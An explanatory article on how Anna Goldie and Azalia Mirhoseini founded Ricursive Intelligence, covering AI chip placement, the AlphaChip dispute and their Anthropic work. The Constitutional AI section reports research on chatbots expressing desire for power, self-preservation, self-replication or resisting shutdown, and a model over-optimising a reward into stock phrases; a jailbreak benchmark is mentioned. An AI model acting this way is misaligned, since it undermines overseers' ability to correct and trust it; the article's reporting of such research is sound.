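# How Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini Came to Found Ricursive Intelligence

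## Chip layout and the founders' first years at Google Brain

The computer scientists Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence, a company in Palo Alto, California, that builds AI to design computer chips. Goldie is its chief executive and Mirhoseini its chief technology officer. When the company announced its launch on 2 December 2025 (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025), the two had been publishing together since 2018, at first from Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group.

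### From architecture to tape-out

To design a chip, a team first chooses its architecture, which covers what the chip has to compute, how much memory it needs and how data moves around inside it. Engineers then write the design as code in a hardware description language such as Verilog, and they spend a good part of the project on verification, checking that the code does what the architects intended. Logic synthesis software translates the code into a netlist, a list of the chip's components and the connections (nets) between them. The netlist contains no positions, so the next stage is physical design, in which engineers decide where the large components go (floorplanning), place the small ones, distribute the clock signal and route the wires. After a last round of checks on timing, power and the factory's manufacturing rules, they send the finished design to the factory, a step called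 tape-out. The software for most of this work is called electronic design automation (EDA) and comes mainly from Synopsys and Cadence.

According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, the whole process takes 18 to 36 months for a chip in the most advanced manufacturing processes. The average design cost is $450–500 million at 5 nanometres and $600–650 million at 3, and human labour makes up half or more of it. Sequoia is an investor in the company and has a reason to favour large numbers, so these are rough magnitudes at best.

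### Why placement is hard

A netlist holds components of very different sizes. Macros are large ready-made components, usually blocks of memory. Standard cells are tiny logic gates, and a modern chip has millions of them or more. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the method Google later named AlphaChip, describes netlists with millions to billions of nodes. Engineers cut a large chip into blocks to make the job manageable, but Mirhoseini said in *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview with both founders, that a single block can still have millions of nodes, all of which need a position and wiring.

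If a block has only 100 macros and a coarse grid offers 1,000 positions for them, there are about 1,000 to the power of 100 ways to arrange the macros, which is a 1 followed by 300 zeros. That count doesn't include the placement of the standard cells.

Searching through a large number of possible layouts is difficult because a computer can't judge each one quickly. Engineers care about power, performance and area, and they learn those figures only after software has placed all the cells and routed the wires. Commercial tools need many hours, and sometimes more than a day, to do this for one layout, according to Mirhoseini and colleagues. The goals also conflict. A layout with short wires may run too many of them through the same spot, a problem known as congestion, and the router then has to send some of them along longer routes.

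Programs have helped with placement since the 1960s. Some split the netlist into ever smaller pieces and place each one separately. Simulated annealing, which became dominant in the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it, along with some early on that make it worse, so that the search does not get stuck. More recent solvers treat components as charged particles that repel one another. All of these methods start from scratch on each new chip, and human experts still had to spend weeks iterating with the tools.

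### Half-perimeter wirelength

Since the true measures take so long, placement programs steer by estimates, and the most common one is half-perimeter wirelength. For each net, the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains all its pins (the points where the wire meets a component) and takes half the rectangle's perimeter:

(largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y)

If a net has pins at (1,1), (4,2) and (3,5), the rectangle around them runs from 1 to 4 horizontally and from 1 to 5 vertically, so the estimate is (4 − 1) + (5 − 1) = 7. For this net, 7 is also the least wire that can join the pins, because chip wires run only horizontally and vertically. The wires could meet at (3,2), which is 3, 1 and 3 units from the three pins. If the program moves the third component so that its pin is at (3,3), the estimate drops to 5. Adding up the estimates for all the nets gives a score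 for the whole layout in a fraction of a second. Mirhoseini and colleagues use a variant that adds 1 in each dimension, so the first estimate would be 9 instead of 7. This adds the same amount to every layout of a given chip, so it doesn't change which layout scores better.

With more pins, the shortest possible wiring can be longer than the wirelength estimate, and real wires take detours around crowded areas. The estimate is still useful because shorter wires tend to go with lower power and better timing. It is less clear how well a placement program can do by relying on it. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* that learning systems trained mainly on wirelength often fall short of expert layouts, and that the choice of reward is the main cause. They train on finished expert layouts instead.

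### Two routes into Google Brain

Goldie worked on language before she worked on chip layout. RAISE Summit's *Anna Goldie*, a speaker biography from 2026, lists a double major at MIT in linguistics and in electrical engineering and computer science, and a master's degree in the latter. The earliest paper listed on dblp's *Anna Goldie* page, from 2009, is about a question-and-answer game for language learners; the next ones, from early 2017, are about conversation models and machine translation. By March 2017 she was at Google Brain, where Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017) compared designs for translation systems in *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*. The study took several hundred training runs and more than 250,000 hours on GPUs, the graphics processors on which most neural networks run.

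Mirhoseini's training was closer to hardware. She earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Sharif University of Technology in Iran and a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Rice University in Texas, according to her Stanford University page. Her biography for SC18, a 2018 supercomputing conference, also lists a best-thesis award at Rice and a gold medal in Iran's national mathematics olympiad. She joined Google Brain through its residency programme and was there by January 2017.

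Mirhoseini's first well-known paper at Google Brain, *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), presented a way to give networks far more parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training) without a matching rise in computation. It was unrelated to chip layout. The team inserted a layer of up to thousands of small "expert" networks, plus a gating network that picks a few of them for each input. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. The gating network kept picking the same experts, so the team added a penalty for uneven use. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters. On a standard language benchmark, a version with 4,096 experts, four of them active for any given input, had 24 percent lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) than models that used about the same computation. The mixture-of-experts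 idea was already more than two decades old, but this paper made it work at scale. RAISE Summit's *Azalia Mirhoseini* lists ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek among the systems that now use it.

### Learning where to run a neural network

The work that led to chips began with Mirhoseini's second paper of 2017 and relies on reinforcement learning. Most machine learning imitates examples. A model trained on many pictures labelled "cat" or "dog" learns to label new ones. Reinforcement learning has no correct answers to copy. *Placement Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020), a short primer for chip designers, explains that a program called a policy observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. In the game of Go, the state is the board, the action is a move and the reward is 1 for a win. Over many attempts, the policy shifts towards actions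 that earn higher rewards. This suits problems where nobody knows the best answer but a computer can score any answer it gets. Goldie and Mirhoseini warn that reinforcement learning is also notoriously difficult to get working.

In *Device Placement Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Mirhoseini, Pham and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning to decide which processor should run each part of a neural network. Large networks often needed several processors, and engineers divided the work by rule of thumb, for instance by putting each layer on its own GPU. Spreading the work out allows parts to run at the same time, but copying data between processors takes time. TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, represents a network as a graph of operations, so the task was to assign each operation to a device.

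The method works as follows. The team first merges operations into groups by hand-written rules, because the policy cannot cope with thousands of separate items; 22,097 operations in a translation model became 280 groups. The policy, itself a neural network, reads the groups in order (the type of operation, the size of its outputs, its connections) and proposes a device for each. Worker machines then run the network under that proposal for ten steps and average the running times, leaving out the first step, which tends to be slow. The training signal R is the square root of the running time, which dampens the huge differences between good and bad placements. With K sampled placements P₁ to P_K, the estimated gradient is

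(1/K) Σ (R(Pᵢ) − B) · ∇ log p(Pᵢ)

where p(Pᵢ) is the probability the policy gave to that placement and B is a running average of recent results. Training moves against this gradient. Suppose B is 2, which corresponds to 4 seconds. A placement that takes 9 seconds has R = 3 and becomes less likely, while one that takes 1 second has R = 1 and becomes more likely. A placement that runs out of memory gets a large fixed penalty. With up to 20 copies of the policy at work, each directing four or eight workers, finding the best placement took 12 to 27 hours.

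The team tested three models: a language model, a translation model and Inception-V3, which classifies images. It compared the learned placements with a single processor, with expert placements and with Scotch, an established program for dividing up graphs. These are the seconds per training step:

| Model | GPUs available | One GPU only | Scotch | Expert | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 2 | 1.57 | 13.43 | 3.81 | 1.57 |
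| Translation | 2 | out of memory | 14.19 | 4.99 | 4.04 |
| Translation | 4 | out of memory | 11.23 | 4.73 | 3.92 |
| Inception-V3 | 2 | 4.60 | 25.24 | 11.22 | 4.60 |
| Inception-V3 | 4 | 4.60 | 23.41 | 10.65 | 3.85 |

The paper's headline claim of placements up to 3.5 times faster is consistent with the policy's advantage over Scotch on translation. The gains over the best alternative are smaller. For the language model, and for Inception-V3 with two GPUs, the policy's best placement put everything on one GPU, which ties with the simplest baseline. On translation, its placements beat the experts' by 23.5 and 20.6 percent by the paper's calculation, or 19 and 17 percent in time saved.

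The advantage held up over full training runs, which is the stronger evidence. Training the translation model took 165.73 hours with the learned placement and 229.57 with the expert one. Inception-V3 trained 19.7 percent faster with the learned placement than under a common scheme in which four GPUs each run a copy of the network and wait for one another. The policy sped up the translation model by balancing the load across processors, and Inception-V3 by cutting the time spent copying data.

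The founders' first joint paper, *A Hierarchical Model for Device Placement* (2018), removed the hand-written grouping, which was the obvious weak point. Mirhoseini and Goldie, its equal first authors, and their colleagues trained two networks together, one to sort operations into 256 groups and the other to assign the groups to devices. On a two-layer translation model, the time per step fell from 2.13 seconds under the expert placement to 0.84, a reduction of 60.6 percent, and on a four-layer version it fell by 53.7 percent. The method still worked without human preparation on the largest graph tested, an eight-layer version with 83,712 operations, but its placement was 4.9 percent slower than the experts'.

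Goldie and Mirhoseini later pointed out another limitation of both versions. The policy had to learn each new network from scratch because the way it represented one graph did not carry over to others. *A Structure-Aware Framework for Learning Device Placements on Computation Graphs* (2024) still uses the same approach, reinforcement learning with a reward based on measured running time.

### From processors to silicon

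At Google Brain the two co-founded ML for Systems, a team that used machine learning to improve computer systems. MIT Technology Review's *Anna Goldie* also names Goldie as its lead. They helped to start a workshop of the same name, which first met in Montreal on 8 December 2018 alongside NIPS (now NeurIPS), a major machine-learning conference, according to the call for papers in SIGARCH's *ML for Systems Workshop* (2018). NIPS's *Machine Learning for Systems* lists three further organisers, Jonathan Raiman, Kevin Swersky and Milad Hashemi. It says the workshop aimed to build a community around a "lightly explored but promising field" and expand into areas including circuit design. The workshop's own site, ML for Systems, cites both device-placement papers as examples of deep learning that "vastly outperforms traditional heuristics". That description is fair for the comparison with Scotch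 but overstates the gains over human experts.

By then the founders had already moved on to chips. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Mirhoseini says the chip project began in 2018, after the device-placement results, when they asked which project would have the most impact in the real world. Goldie gives a larger motive. Neural networks had existed for decades but became effective only with powerful chips, so AI might now in turn help improve chips by removing bottlenecks in their design. The founders were speaking to their own investor seven years later and had every reason to make their path look more planned than it was. But Juskalian (2019), in the profile *Azalia Mirhoseini*, had already described her as wanting to use AI to "develop better computers and close the loop", so at least the idea was not invented for the company.

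Mirhoseini also recalls that they "didn't know much at all" about how chip design worked and relied on the engineers of Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). That probably understates her experience a little. Her 2018 biography lists papers at DAC and ICCAD, two leading design automation conferences, though she says she had not worked on placement there.

In the abstract the new problem looked like the old one, and Goldie and Mirhoseini present the two as cases of a single task, mapping the nodes of a graph onto a limited set of locations:

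| | Device placement | Chip placement |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | operations of a neural network | macros and standard cells |
| Locations | processors | cells of a grid on the chip |
| Typical constraint | memory of each processor | macros must not overlap |
| True objective | running time | power, performance and area |
| Time for one measurement | seconds to minutes | hours, sometimes over a day |

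The last row mattered most in practice. For device placement, the team could run every proposal on real hardware and use the result as the reward. Reinforcement learning needs tens or hundreds of thousands of such results, and at one day per chip evaluation, 100,000 evaluations run one after another would take more than 270 years. The founders therefore needed a substitute that was computable in milliseconds and still tracked the real objective. They began with half-perimeter wirelength, which Goldie says they had picked up from academic papers.

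## AlphaChip: the method, its use at Google and the dispute over its results

When Goldie and Mirhoseini showed the TPU engineers a program that optimised half-perimeter wirelength, the engineers were "actually kind of angry", Goldie recalls in the Sequoia Capital interview. They wanted to see wirelength after routing, congestion, timing violations, power and area, so the researchers worked with them to rebuild the cost function. Mustafa Yazgan, from the TPU team, wrote fast estimates of congestion and density. The group then ran a commercial tool on the resulting layouts to check that those with good scores also did well on the metrics the engineers cared about. Goldie says the researchers brought the TPU team new data every week for a couple of years.

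In their April 2020 preprint, Mirhoseini and colleagues rewarded the program only for short wires and low congestion, and treated density as a fixed limit. The 2021 *Nature* paper by Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, also included density in the reward.

### How AlphaChip lays out a block

AlphaChip starts with an empty grid, on average about 30 rows by 30 columns, and places the macros one at a time, largest first so that there is room for them. At each step the program rules out the cells where the macro would overlap another or push the density over a limit. The policy network assigns a probability to each remaining cell, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities.

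After the last macro, the program needs a rough idea of where the standard cells would go. Clustering software has already grouped the millions of cells into a few thousand clusters. A force-directed method, which treats wires as springs that pull connected components together, spreads the clusters over the grid. Only then does the policy get a reward; every earlier move earns 0. For a placement p of a netlist g, the reward is

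R(p, g) = −Wirelength(p, g) − λ · Congestion(p, g) − γ · Density(p, g)

Wirelength is the half-perimeter estimate, and congestion is the average over the most crowded tenth of the grid cells. The weights λ and γ were both 0.01 in the *Nature* experiments. The formula has no term for timing or power because they take too long to measure.

A graph neural network also gives the policy a description of the circuit. It represents each macro and each cluster as a list of numbers, which at first describe little more than its type, size, position and connections. The network then repeatedly computes new numbers for each connection from those of the two components it joins, and gives each component the average of its connections' numbers. After a few rounds, a component's numbers also contain information about its neighbours in the circuit. The team first trained this network separately to predict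 the reward of 10,000 finished placements, then built it into the policy.

This design was meant to let the policy apply what it had learned to new chips, which the device-placement policies couldn't do. For the main results, the team pre-trained the policy on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours and then fine-tuned it on each new block for up to 6 hours. On Ariane, an open-source processor core, the pre-trained policy converged more than 30 hours sooner than one trained from scratch. Pre-training on 20 blocks also gave better placements than pre-training on 2 or 5.

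### The 2021 comparison

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested the method on five TPU blocks that were not in the training set. They compared it with the previous TPU's manual layouts, which engineers had refined over several months, and with RePlAce, an academic program from UC San Diego that uses the charged-particle approach. A commercial tool placed the standard cells and measured the results. A timing violation is the amount by which a signal arrives too late. For the first two blocks, the table gives the worst violation and the total over all late paths. Lower values are better throughout.

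| Block | Method | Worst violation (ps) | Total violation (ns) | Power (W) | Wirelength (m) | Horizontal congestion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RePlAce | 374 | 233.7 | 3.70 | 52.14 | 1.82 |
| 1 | Manual | 136 | 47.6 | 3.74 | 51.12 | 0.13 |
| 1 | AlphaChip | 84 | 23.3 | 3.59 | 51.29 | 0.34 |
| 2 | RePlAce | 97 | 6.6 | 3.52 | 61.07 | 1.58 |
| 2 | Manual | 75 | 98.1 | 3.56 | 62.92 | 0.23 |
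| 2 | AlphaChip | 59 | 170.0 | 3.13 | 59.11 | 0.45 |

On Block 1, AlphaChip clearly won on timing and power, but its wires were very slightly longer than those in the manual layout. On Block 2, it had the lowest power and the shortest wires, but its total timing violation was worse than that of both baselines.

AlphaChip had the smallest worst timing violation on all five blocks, but its total timing violation was larger than the manual layout's on three. RePlAce had the shortest wires on Blocks 3, 4 and 5, though the team judged its layouts for Blocks 1, 2 and 3 unusable because of timing or congestion. The abstract's phrase "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics" is therefore generous. It would have been fair to say that AlphaChip produced usable and often better layouts in hours instead of months, which is still impressive.

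### Use in Google's chips

Whether Google used AlphaChip in real chips is much easier to establish than whether AlphaChip beats other methods. *That Chip Has Sailed*, a 2024 paper by Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, who was senior author on the *Nature* paper, reports that Google taped out 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e in August 2020, 15 in TPU v5p in September 2021 and 25 in Trillium, the next generation, in October 2022. Seven more went into Axion, Google's data-centre CPU.

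Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the September 2024 post that gave the method its name, covers the same three TPU generations. It reports that the chip company MediaTek extended the method for its own chips. Google used AlphaChip in one more TPU after the post, so the founders now count four generations.

Adoption was slow because each block of a TPU is the responsibility of an engineer or a small team, who take the blame if anything goes wrong. Goldie says the AI layouts looked strange to them, with macros in curves or doughnut shapes instead of neat rows. She says a layout had to be better on every metric before an engineer would choose it.

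Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher and the method's most persistent critic, offers another explanation for Google's use of it. In *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), he suggests that Google may have been "dogfooding", that is, using its own product even if it was inferior, on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because Google cares far more about a multi-billion-dollar chip programme than about a research paper. Their reply is partly persuasive. Nearly all the evidence that Google used the method comes from Google and the founders, but it is specific, and Markov's argument doesn't deny the use.

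Still, an engineer who prefers an AlphaChip layout to their own has not compared it with every alternative. The closest to such a comparison is a blind study that the team ran in May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts by their final metrics, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. Goldie and colleagues say that the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons, so nobody outside Google can check these results.

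### Chatterjee's paper and lawsuit

The first serious challenge came from inside Google. Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineer whose job included evaluating the project, and several colleagues argued in a paper called *Stronger Baselines* that the *Nature* team had compared AlphaChip with a weak version of simulated annealing. According to Markov, Chatterjee's group gave annealing two more kinds of move and a better starting layout, and gave both methods the same computing resources. Annealing then usually beat AlphaChip, on 20 TPU blocks and on 17 public circuits from IBM.

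Google refused to let them publish. A company committee concluded in February 2022 that the experiments did not support the claims. Goldie and colleagues say they had given the committee short scripts, and that with these AlphaChip did much better than in the draft and beat the improved annealing. The two sides' numbers for the TPU blocks contradict each other, and outsiders can't test either set because the blocks are secret. The IBM circuits are public, and Markov reports that researchers at UC San Diego later reached similar conclusions on them.

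Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022. He sued for wrongful termination, alleging fraud and scientific misconduct in the AlphaChip research. In response, Goldie and colleagues cite a Google investigator's sworn declaration that Chatterjee had said he "did not have evidence to support his suspicion of fraud". Google and Chatterjee settled in May 2024, so the case produced no finding on the research.

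### The UC San Diego tests

The best public evidence on whether AlphaChip beats other methods comes from a group led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, who had also co-written RePlAce. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues published a first assessment in 2023 and a larger, peer-reviewed one, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in 2025. In 2023 they found that annealing, human designers and a commercial program from Cadence all did better than AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues objected that they had not run the method as published, and the 2025 study was largely an answer to those objections:

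| | *Nature* paper | UC San Diego, 2023 | UC San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | none | Google's released model |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Parallel jobs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Chip technology | 7 nm or smaller | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

Goldie and colleagues' strongest objection to the 2023 test is that it left out pre-training. They compare this to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by a version that had never seen a game of Go. Cheng and colleagues reply that, according to Google's own instructions, training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the published ones, and that Google released no pre-trained model until August 2024. Both replies are fair, but the lack of a released model only excuses leaving out pre-training and doesn't show that pre-training makes no difference.

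On computing power, Cheng and colleagues cite a Google follow-up paper for their claim that more collecting jobs speed up training without changing the final quality. They also doubled the suggested number of training rounds, because Goldie and colleagues had complained that the 2023 runs stopped too early. Their results on Google's own version of Ariane help to check whether they ran the method properly. Their pre-trained AlphaChip reached a cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 Google published, while annealing reached a lower cost still, 0.750.

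These are the routed wirelengths from 2025, in metres, with the pre-trained AlphaChip:

| Design | AlphaChip | Annealing | RePlAce | Cadence | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | 5.00 | 3.98 | 5.13 | 4.06 | 4.68 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 33.17 | 28.94 | 26.85 | 23.14 | 25.92 |
| MemPool, 45 nm | 112.49 | 115.23 | 113.32 | 102.91 | 107.60 |
| Ariane, 7 nm | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
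| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 8.88 | 7.27 | 6.72 | 6.10 | 6.52 |
| MemPool, 7 nm | 27.21 | 26.90 | 26.24 | 23.26 | 24.57 |

Cadence's program produced shorter wires than AlphaChip every time, by 9 to 31 percent. Goldie and colleagues had called it unfair to compare their method with commercial software released years later, so Cheng and colleagues also ran the 2019 version on the 7 nm Ariane, where it used 0.88 metres of wire to AlphaChip's 1.01. AlphaChip did beat the human layout on that design, and it had a smaller total timing violation than annealing in most of the comparisons. Pre-training also mattered more than the critics had suggested. It cut AlphaChip's wirelength by 31 percent on the 45 nm BlackParrot, and training failed without it on an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros.

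AlphaChip used far more computing than the other two methods on the 45 nm BlackParrot. It took 64 hours on 8 GPUs and hundreds of processor threads, while annealing took 11 hours on 80 threads and Cadence's program took 20 minutes on 8 threads.

The reward seems to be part of the problem. On the 7 nm BlackParrot, AlphaChip's layout scored 0.91 on the measure it is trained to minimize, against 1.19 for the human layout. After routing, though, its wires were 36 percent longer than the human layout's, and its worst timing violation was 201 ps against 89 ps. Cheng and colleagues gave congestion and density weights of 0.5 each, the first because it was the default in Google's code and the second on the advice of Google engineers. At those weights, the two terms far outweigh wirelength. Across 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, they found only a weak correlation between the score and final wirelength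 or power, and almost none with timing. Goldie and colleagues respond that weak proxies are normal in machine learning and that the weights probably need retuning for older technologies. The second point can't explain a failure at 7 nm, unless the academic 7 nm process differs from the real one in a relevant way.

Goldie and colleagues turned out to be right about one criticism, which concerned AlphaChip's starting positions. The 2023 study had found that AlphaChip benefited from starting positions supplied by a commercial tool, which the *Nature* paper did not describe. Goldie and colleagues tested a TPU block without those positions and saw no loss of quality. Cheng and colleagues also saw no loss of quality in 2025.

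Nobody outside Google has tested AlphaChip the way Google uses it, on TPU blocks after pre-training on earlier TPU blocks. The method may well do best under those conditions. Even Markov grants that pre-training could help when engineers revise nearly the same design several times.

### Markov's critique and the *Nature* inquiry

Markov first set out his case in a June 2023 preprint, *The False Dawn*, and published a later version in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, in November 2024. He cross-checked *Stronger Baselines* and the 2023 UC San Diego study against the *Nature* paper, and ran no new experiments. The *Nature* paper alone supports several of his points. The six hours given in its abstract exclude 48 hours of pre-training, and it reports results for only five blocks. The team also gave RePlAce a netlist of clusters, although RePlAce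 was designed for millions of separate cells.

His best point is that AlphaChip's advantage in timing may be noise. Its results looked strongest on timing, even though the reward contains no timing term. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the same 7 nm design, the total timing violation ranged from 60 to 355 ns. Given that variation, a lead of 23.3 ns against 47.6 ns on one block is weak evidence of better timing, though pre-trained runs may vary less.

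Other charges are weaker. Markov suspects that test blocks leaked into the training data and alleges cherry-picking, but Goldie and colleagues say he has no evidence for either. They also dispute that the work can't be reproduced, saying that another Google team replicated the results before releasing the code in 2022 and that every line of the learning method is public. Cheng and colleagues counter that two important functions are available only as compiled programs, and that as of November 2025 nobody else had published a successful reproduction.

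Goldie and colleagues also report that Markov co-wrote *Stronger Baselines* and was a senior employee of Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that his article disclosed neither. The co-authorship matters because he presents the two studies as separate confirmations of each other. The ACM has since put an expression of concern on the article and is investigating its "content and transparency of disclosure". Markov's technical points have to be judged on the data he cites, and the 2025 study, which he did not write, supports most of them.

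*Nature* held its own inquiry. In September 2023 the editors added a note that the paper's performance claims were in question. That month Kahng retracted the commentary he had written to introduce the paper in the same issue, because new information about the methods had changed his assessment. The inquiry ended in April 2024. In a letter that Goldie and colleagues quote, a *Nature* editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 the journal removed the note and published an addendum with more detail on the method. Markov was not persuaded and told Communications of the ACM, "It's not better than annealing". The inquiry's outcome is good evidence against misconduct but much weaker evidence on whether AlphaChip is the best way to place macros, since the paper the editors cleared had compared it with only a few alternatives.

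### The founders' explanation

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Mirhoseini and Goldie attributed part of the hostility to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's name for a pattern in AI research: general methods that improve with more data and computation tend to overtake methods built on human expertise. Goldie said she had expected anger from the physical designers, whose jobs seemed at risk, but they were sceptical at first and were persuaded once they saw enough data. The people who were upset, she said, had developed the earlier methods, and it hurts to see outsiders beat years of your work with something simpler.

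This is probably partly true, since Kahng and Markov had both spent much of their careers on placement. But it fits Kahng less well, because he introduced the paper to *Nature*'s readers before he turned against it. The bitter lesson also depends on the general method winning once it has enough computation. Cheng and colleagues estimated that AlphaChip used 24 times as much computation as annealing on the 45 nm BlackParrot, and it still produced longer wires.

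## Anthropic, Stanford and Google DeepMind: the work on language models

Goldie and Mirhoseini seem to have left Google in the summer of 2022, before most of the public dispute over AlphaChip. They joined Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and later returned to Google to work at Google DeepMind, which had absorbed Google Brain in 2023. Mirhoseini also became a professor at Stanford.

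### Dating the moves

The founders' biographies give the order of these jobs but no dates, so the dates have to come mostly from papers. RAISE Summit calls both founders early Anthropic employees, and its biography of Mirhoseini puts Anthropic between Google Brain and Google DeepMind. In their 2024 reply to the AlphaChip critics, Goldie and colleagues mention that they sent out new contact details in August 2022, probably about when they changed employers. Goldie's publication list on dblp includes four Anthropic papers she wrote with Mirhoseini, dated from November 2022 to October 2023.

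One or both of them may have left Anthropic before the last of these papers appeared that October, since papers often come out months after the work. Mirhoseini's Stanford profile already lists a course for autumn 2023. Her first dated link to Google DeepMind is a paper from July 2024, and Goldie's is from November 2024. Mirhoseini held the DeepMind job alongside her professorship; an older Stanford biography says she "also spends time" there. Both became senior staff research scientists at DeepMind. A joint paper from April 2025 lists them only at Stanford, but that is weak evidence that they had left DeepMind by then.

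Very large teams build Claude and Google's Gemini language models, and no public document separates out what Goldie or Mirhoseini contributed, so their individual roles are hard to determine. RAISE Summit says Goldie "developed frontier models such as Claude and Gemini", and Stanford University says Mirhoseini worked at Anthropic on the capabilities and reliability of language models. Goldie is a little more specific in the Sequoia Capital interview, where she says the two worked on synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generates, for language models and coding tasks "across Claude and Gemini".

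### Constitutional AI

The usual way to make a chatbot behave well is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Crowdworkers typically compare tens of thousands of pairs of answers, and a second network, the preference model, learns to predict which answer they would choose. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to give answers that the preference model scores highly. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human judgments about harm with a model's judgments, guided by 16 short written principles.

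Their first stage starts from a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. The team gives it a prompt meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, then asks it to criticise its answer according to one of the principles and rewrite it. In the paper's example, the first answer recommends a hacking app, and the rewrite advises against hacking the wifi because it invades the neighbour's privacy. The team runs four rounds of criticism and rewriting, each with a randomly drawn principle. It then trains a fresh model on the rewrites, which come from 182,831 prompts, and on ordinary helpful answers.

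In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model answers a multiple-choice question about which one better fits a principle, and the team trains the preference model on the probabilities it gives to the two options. Keeping probabilities such as 0.8 and 0.2 worked much better than rounding them to 1 and 0. The rest is the same as in RLHF. Humans still supplied the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness.

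Crowdworkers found the resulting 52-billion-parameter model less harmful than the RLHF models at a given level of helpfulness, and it almost never evaded a question. The test somewhat favoured the new model, because the team told the crowdworkers to mark down evasive answers, while the older human data used to train the RLHF models had probably rewarded them.

The model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate, and large models did about as well when they rewrote their answers without criticizing them first. Using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness scores. With too much training, the model added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies, so a better score did not always mean a better result, as in chip placement.

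*Constitutional AI* has 51 authors. Its statement of contributions credits Jared Kaplan with developing the main ideas, in discussion with three colleagues, and Yuntao Bai with most of the experiments. The statement does not mention Goldie or Mirhoseini.

### Specific and general principles

The follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), tested how detailed the principles need to be. It dealt with subtler problems than wifi hacking, in chatbot answers that expressed a desire for power, self-preservation, self-replication or an identity of the chatbot's own, or a liking for risk.

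The team trained one preference model on four principles for each of these five traits. They trained another only on the principle of choosing the answer that was best for humanity. The paper describes this as a single principle, though the team worded it nine ways. They gave the preference models about 1,000 questions on each of nine related traits, such as a desire not to be shut down. Each question had a harmless answer and a risky one, and the team counted how often the harmless answer got the higher score.

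The general version came close to the specific one on several traits. It did worst on the desire for an identity, where it chose correctly nearly 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It worked at 175 billion parameters but not at 52 billion. The general version also recognised ordinary harmful answers better than a preference model trained on human judgments of harm, although its own training data didn't cover them.

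Kundu and colleagues then used the general preference model to train chatbots. When they added human comparisons for helpfulness, the chatbot was as helpful as one trained with the original constitution and nearly as harmless. It also expressed much less interest in power or survival. A chatbot trained without the human comparisons became evasive after about 250 steps.

Kundu and colleagues mainly found that one general principle can replace much of a long list of specific ones, though specific principles still give finer control over particular harms. They call it a "potentially huge problem" that the model has to decide what is good for humanity, and that its answer depends on its training data in ways nobody understands well. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias may be hard to spot before people use the system. Kundu and colleagues also acknowledge that a chatbot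 that no longer talks about wanting power is not necessarily safer.

This paper has 36 authors. Sandipan Kundu wrote it and ran most of the experiments. Goldie and Mirhoseini are in a remaining group credited with "unpublished models, infrastructure, or other contributions". Their work at Anthropic may have been substantial, but these papers don't show them inventing either method. The papers do show that they worked at a company where models were starting to produce the training data. Kundu and colleagues, for instance, had a model write 97,706 questions from 44 hand-written examples.

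### Stanford and repeated sampling

Goldie had begun a doctorate at Stanford while at Google Brain. According to MIT Technology Review's biography from that time, she was in the university's natural language processing group, with Christopher Manning as her adviser. Two of her papers with Manning came out in 2024. RAPTOR is about retrieving information from documents for language models, and h4rm3l is a benchmark of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. She has since completed the doctorate, though her biographies don't give the year.

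Mirhoseini founded the Scaling Intelligence Lab at Stanford to develop "scalable and self-improving AI systems". Most of the work listed in the lab's *Our Publications* is about language models, but some is close to hardware. KernelBench (2025) tests whether language models can write efficient GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor. Goldie co-authored *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025), a paper on improving a model's reasoning without making the model larger.

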